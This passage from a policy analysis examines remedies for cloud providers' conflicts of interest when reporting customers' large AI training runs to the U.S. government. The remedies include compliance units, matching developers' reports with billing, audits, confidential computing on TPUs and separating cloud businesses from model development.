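The broader reading is probably right. The U.S. Department of Commerce expressly limited the two-year retention rule, which comes just before the need-to-know clause, to identity records, but did not limit the need-to-know clause that way. On either reading, the protection against employees is weak. A provider's programme "must" include ways to keep the records from third parties, but these only "should" include ways to keep them from employees without a need to know.

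Commerce could have fixed this by adding one sentence to § 7.308 that barred providers from using anything they collect for a training report for other purposes. The statute that the FCC enforced against Verizon is a model for such a rule.

A ban like that is easier to enforce when only a few people have the information. Google could give the work to a compliance unit whose staff never work on Gemini or sell cloud services, and whose head reports to the board rather than to the head of Google Cloud. Sales staff and data-centre engineers would pass information to the unit but get none back. Software would log each time someone opened a customer's file, and an outside auditor would review the log. Heim and colleagues note that providers already audit employees' access to customers' data in a similar way, so the extra cost should be small.

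Staffing the unit is harder, because the Google engineers who are best at recognising a large training run mostly build Gemini. The unit could hire its own experts, or borrow a Gemini engineer for a difficult case and then keep her out of model planning for some months.

A compliance unit does little to make the reports more accurate, because Google would still pay the unit's staff and own part of Anthropic. The unit also wouldn't make Google report the training of its own models.

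### Getting the reports from developers

BIS could have asked Google's customers directly about training dates and stolen model weights, instead of making Google ask them. In September 2024 it proposed a rule to do this for American developers (Federal Register, 2024).

Any US person that conducted a training run of more than 10^26 operations, or planned one within six months, would have had to notify BIS every quarter. The same requirement would have applied to anyone who acquired or built a computing cluster above the size set in Executive Order 14110 with links faster than 300 gigabits per second. BIS would then have sent the developer questions about its training, its protection of the model weights and its safety test results, and the developer would have had 30 days to answer.

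Google would have had to report both as the developer of Gemini and as the owner of the clusters. Anthropic would have described its plans directly to BIS without telling Google anything. BIS relied on the Defense Production Act, which forbids officials from publishing these reports unless the president decides that withholding them would be contrary to the national defence.

BIS expected the rule to cover no more than 15 companies and to take them a combined 5,000 hours a year. Even if only five companies had to report, each would spend about 1,000 hours, or half of one employee's working year, which is trivial next to the cost of the training runs.

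The proposal covered only US persons, so Cohere and AI21 Labs would still have had to send their plans through Google under the customer rule. To protect them too, BIS would have needed to adopt BSA's suggestion that foreign customers report directly to the government.

#### Matching two sets of records

Developers' reports are more useful if officials can compare them with cloud providers' bills. Suppose a developer rents 100,000 Ironwood TPUs for 60 days. At 34 percent of peak speed, Google's bill implies:

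100,000 × (2,307 × 10^12) × 0.34 × 5,184,000 seconds ≈ 4.1 × 10^26 operations

If the developer reports a training run of 1.5 × 10^26 operations, the billed compute is about 2.7 times what the run used. That is plausible, because Egan and Heim put a developer's total compute use at two to four times that of the training run. If the developer reports only 5 × 10^25 operations, the billed compute is eight times what the run used, and officials should ask how the rest was used.

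The comparison also checks Google's records. Even at full speed, the chips could have performed only 1.2 × 10^27 operations in 60 days. If the developer reports 2 × 10^27, either it did some of the work elsewhere or Google left chips out of its records. If a customer says it trained on TPUs and Google sends no record for it, the omission is obvious.

This arrangement requires Google to send only names, chip counts and dates, which it already has. Google never learns when a run will end or whether anyone has stolen the weights, and it has very little to decide.

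Matching is too crude to catch smaller lies. A developer might use 3.8 × 10^26 operations in total, of which its final run takes 1.9 × 10^26. If it reported a run of 9.5 × 10^25, just under the threshold, the computing it was billed for would be only four times the reported run. Officials would need measurements from the chips, or the developer's own training logs, to find the discrepancy. Officials would also miss a false report if the provider colluded in it.

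Google's own runs are harder to check because nobody bills Google for using TPUs. Heim and colleagues suggest a registry of sales and transfers of advanced chips, which could help. Suppose manufacturers had delivered five million TPUs, and customers' reports and contracts accounted for three million. Google could be using at most two million itself. This limit is loose, since Google also needs TPUs to run Search and answer Gemini users' questions, but it would not rely solely on what Google reports.

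#### What became of the proposal

Comments closed on 11 October 2024. President Trump revoked the executive order behind the proposal about three months later, and BIS does not appear to have finalised the proposal.

The proposed reporting rule for AI developers might be easier to revive than the customer reports. BIS based it partly on Biden's order, which has been revoked, but also on the Defense Production Act and a 2012 order that delegated the president's powers under the Act to Commerce. The revocation left both of those in place. BIS had already sent AI developers a compulsory survey in January 2024, three days before it published the customer proposal. A new survey would be a quick way to start, though Heim and colleagues doubt that the Act can support permanent oversight.

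### Inspectors, auditors and whistleblowers

An inspector making the spot checks that Heim and colleagues recommend would pick some of Google's large accounts, including ones that Google hadn't reported. She would compare each customer's bills with the questions Google had asked and the assumptions it had made about the customer's chips. This would show whether Google had questioned a competitor much more closely than a partner.

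There aren't many accounts to inspect. Google has nearly 100 TPU customers, including AI developers, trading firms, retailers and universities, according to Vahdat (2026), in *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max*. Suppose inspectors chose 20 of 100 accounts at random each year, and Google had wrongly failed to report three partners. The chance of choosing at least one of them would be:

1 − (80/100 × 79/99 × 78/98) ≈ 49 percent

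Each partner would have a 20 percent chance of being chosen for inspection. If a fifth of those inspections led to the maximum penalty, the risk of that penalty would be 4 percent, twice the risk needed to make the provider report a partly owned competitor in the earlier example. That would be far too low for a stake as large as Google's in Anthropic, where the risk had to be about 73 percent on a $1 billion order.

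Inspectors would have more trouble with the use test. If a compliance officer told a Gemini manager about a competitor's schedule over lunch, there would be no record of it, but a colleague might have overheard. Heim and colleagues suggest a whistleblower scheme. The 2024 proposal let employees report violations but offered them no reward or protection from dismissal. BIS would need to add both, because an employee who reports Google risks losing a very well-paid career.

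#### Licences

Heim and colleagues also suggest licensing cloud providers, as governments license the operators of other critical infrastructure. In the longer term, they want rules that keep providers sufficiently independent of their customers. A provider that broke the rules could lose its licence or its access to the most advanced AI chips.

Losing access to chips would be a weaker threat to Google than to a company that buys everything from Nvidia, because Google designs its own chips, although it still depends on outside factories to make them. Withdrawing the licence would hurt Google badly, but it would also cut off the AI developers that the rule was supposed to protect. Officials would probably be too reluctant to carry out either threat for it to deter ordinary favouritism, so fines and public findings are more credible.

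#### Conflict-of-interest rules

A private auditor that Google chose and paid would have a conflict of interest of its own. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules for firms that audit AI developers. Auditors would have to disclose their financial ties, work under standard terms so that companies couldn't shop for a lenient firm, and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. An "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that oversees the accounting firms of US public companies, could revoke an auditor's accreditation.

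Some of these proposals come from people who work for organisations that assess AI companies and would benefit from more demand for audits. But the proposals would also restrict those organisations, which makes the advice more credible.

Google would fail these standards if it tried to audit Anthropic, because it is one of Anthropic's largest shareholders. It could instead give its billing records to a firm with no stake in either company, and that firm could decide which customers to question and what to report. The same firm could examine Google's own training, since Brundage and colleagues want auditors to see how a company allocates its computing.

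This would take most of the doubtful decisions away from Google, but it couldn't guarantee that Google was handing over everything. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance, and an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level. They judge that the top two levels aren't yet feasible.

#### Outside assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

Two AI developers have given outsiders access. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given employee-like access to six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the assessors to delay publication.

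There is already some evidence that such assessors will criticise their hosts. METR said in November that Anthropic's August risk report had understated how much its AI progress was accelerating. But in a separate METR assessment that month, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

A cloud provider could admit assessors in the same way and let them see how it divided its chips between customers and its own researchers. But Anthropic and OpenAI invited their assessors and agreed the terms with them. A company misusing competitors' information would be unlikely to invite assessors, so a reporting rule would have to make access compulsory and let the government set the limits on redaction.

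### Hiding the customer's work from Google

Confidential computing protects a customer's code and data even from the company that owns the machine. The processor keeps them in a sealed, encrypted area called a trusted execution environment, and can produce a signed record of which software is running there. Checking that record is called attestation.

A customer could use attestation to prove one fact about a training run and keep the rest secret. BIS might publish a small program that counts operations. The customer would run it in the sealed area alongside its training software, and the hardware would sign both the count and a digital fingerprint of the program. BIS would check that the fingerprint matched its published program and then read the count. Google would not need to see the code, the data or the result.

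Heim and colleagues warn that nobody has fully validated such techniques in commercial data centres. Researchers have also done less work on proving facts about training runs than on auditing finished models. One proposed method for verifying training data requires the developer to show sensitive data to the verifier, which would defeat the purpose if the verifier were Google.

#### What Google offers on TPUs

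Google already runs a sealed TPU system for its own products. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes a system that uses Gemini models to process sensitive data from people's phones and prevents Google's staff from reading it. Administrators can't log in to the TPU machines, which run only approved software. Google calls this protection "comparable to a typical TEE" (trusted execution environment). The system runs finished Gemini models and does not train customers' models.

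For cloud customers, Google's confidential computing has so far relied mainly on other companies' chips. Lugani and Narjala (2026), in *Verifiable, private AI*, announced new protected services on Nvidia GPUs, which Google advertises for running and fine-tuning models. Apple has put part of its Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests from its users' devices, on Google's machines. Google Cloud (2026) credits Intel and Nvidia as well as its own engineers with helping to meet Apple's privacy requirements. So Apple, which competes with Google, is already willing to process its users' data in Google's data centres, provided that Google can't see the data.

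In November 2026 Google announced a forthcoming confidential TPU for customers, the TPU 8tx. Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* recommends it for confidential use of finished models and for "small-scale training". For the largest training runs, Google recommends a different chip, the TPU 8t, and doesn't advertise a confidential mode for it. The runs that a government would most want to know about would therefore use a chip without the advertised protection.

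That gap may not last. Tom's Hardware's *Google adds two new specialized chips for AI agents and security* reports that the two systems use the same TPU silicon. The 8tx pairs it with an AMD host processor instead of Google's Arm-based one and connects the chips through a different network. This suggests Google could build a confidential system for large training runs without designing a new AI chip, although protecting thousands of linked chips may be much harder than protecting a few.

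#### Trusting the company that designed the chip

Attestation on a TPU depends on Google. In Private AI Compute, the proof starts from Titan, a security chip that Google designed, and from keys installed at the factory. Google then compares each machine's software with its internal list of approved values. An outside firm has reviewed the system's design, but when Google described the system in 2025, it had not yet let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence.

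A competitor that doesn't trust Google to keep its plans secret would therefore have to trust Google's hardware to do so. BIS would also have to trust that hardware before accepting a proof about a run on TPUs. The problem would be worst for Gemini, because Google would be the developer, the owner of the machines and the designer of the chip used to verify them.

An independent verifier can reduce this dependence. Lugani and Narjala explain that customers of Confidential Space, a Google service for sharing sensitive data, can now have Intel check the environment before they release their encryption keys. A similar arrangement for TPUs would help more if the verifier could also examine the chip's design and take apart samples from Google's data centres. That would be expensive, and Google would have to show outsiders some of its most valuable designs.

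Even with perfect encryption, Google would still know how many chips a customer had, how much power the chips used and when they were busy. Encryption might also prevent Google from reading some measurements it would otherwise use to check a customer's claims. Confidential computing would therefore work best alongside direct reports from developers, with the signed count replacing Google's estimate.

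### Separating the cloud from the models

The most drastic remedy is to stop any company from both renting out chips and building models. Heim and colleagues point out that many industries restrict what the owner of a platform may do on it, and suggest doing the same for cloud computing. They would also consider using antitrust law to limit the partnerships that create the strongest incentives to collude.

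If Google had to spin off its cloud business, the new company would have no Gemini team that could use competitors' plans. A spin-off would also be the simplest remedy for Google's own training, because Gemini's developers would have to rent their chips like other customers. A rule that covered American customers would then cover Gemini automatically, and officials could check Gemini's reports against an outside company's records.

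But a separate cloud company could still report badly. It would want to keep its customers, like the provider in the earlier example that stayed silent about the drug company. It would also lose the engineers who knew most about large training runs. And if it kept the Anthropic shares, it would still have a reason to protect Anthropic.

Splitting up Google would be very disruptive. Vahdat describes how Google first designed TPUs for its own needs, such as voice recognition and translation. The chip designers still work for the same company as some of their most demanding users, and a split would make it harder for them to work together. To treat competitors equally, the government would also have to break up Amazon and Microsoft. That would be far out of proportion to a rule that might produce a few dozen reports a year, though regulators might have other reasons to want a split, such as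 cloud prices or access to scarce chips.

Google could sell its shares in Anthropic far more easily, but this might only reverse its bias. In the earlier example, before counting penalties, the provider gained from reporting a competitor only if it owned no stake in that competitor. Without the shares, Google would have less reason to protect Anthropic and more reason to report it too eagerly.

A better compromise would keep Google intact but require its model developers to sign a contract with Google Cloud for their chips, with the same metering and record-keeping as an outside customer. The prices would be somewhat artificial, and the same shareholders would still profit from both businesses. But officials would get records of Gemini's training in the same form as everyone else's, and Google would have to do little more than some extra accounting.

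The table compares the remedies on the assumption that a new rule would cover American as well as foreign developers.

| Remedy | Use | Accuracy | Equal treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Need-to-know clause | Weak | No | No |
| Ban on other uses, with a separate compliance unit | Mostly | No | No |
| Direct reports from developers, matched with bills | Yes | Mostly, unless the companies collude | Partly, since nobody bills Google |
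| Compulsory spot checks and independent auditors | Partly | Mostly | Yes, if they can inspect Google's own training |
| Confidential computing | Mostly, if the customer trusts the chip | Partly | Weak, since Google designs the chip |
| Sale of shares in customers | No | Partly | No |
| Internal contract for Gemini's chips | No | No | Mostly |
| Full separation of cloud and models | Yes | Partly | Yes |
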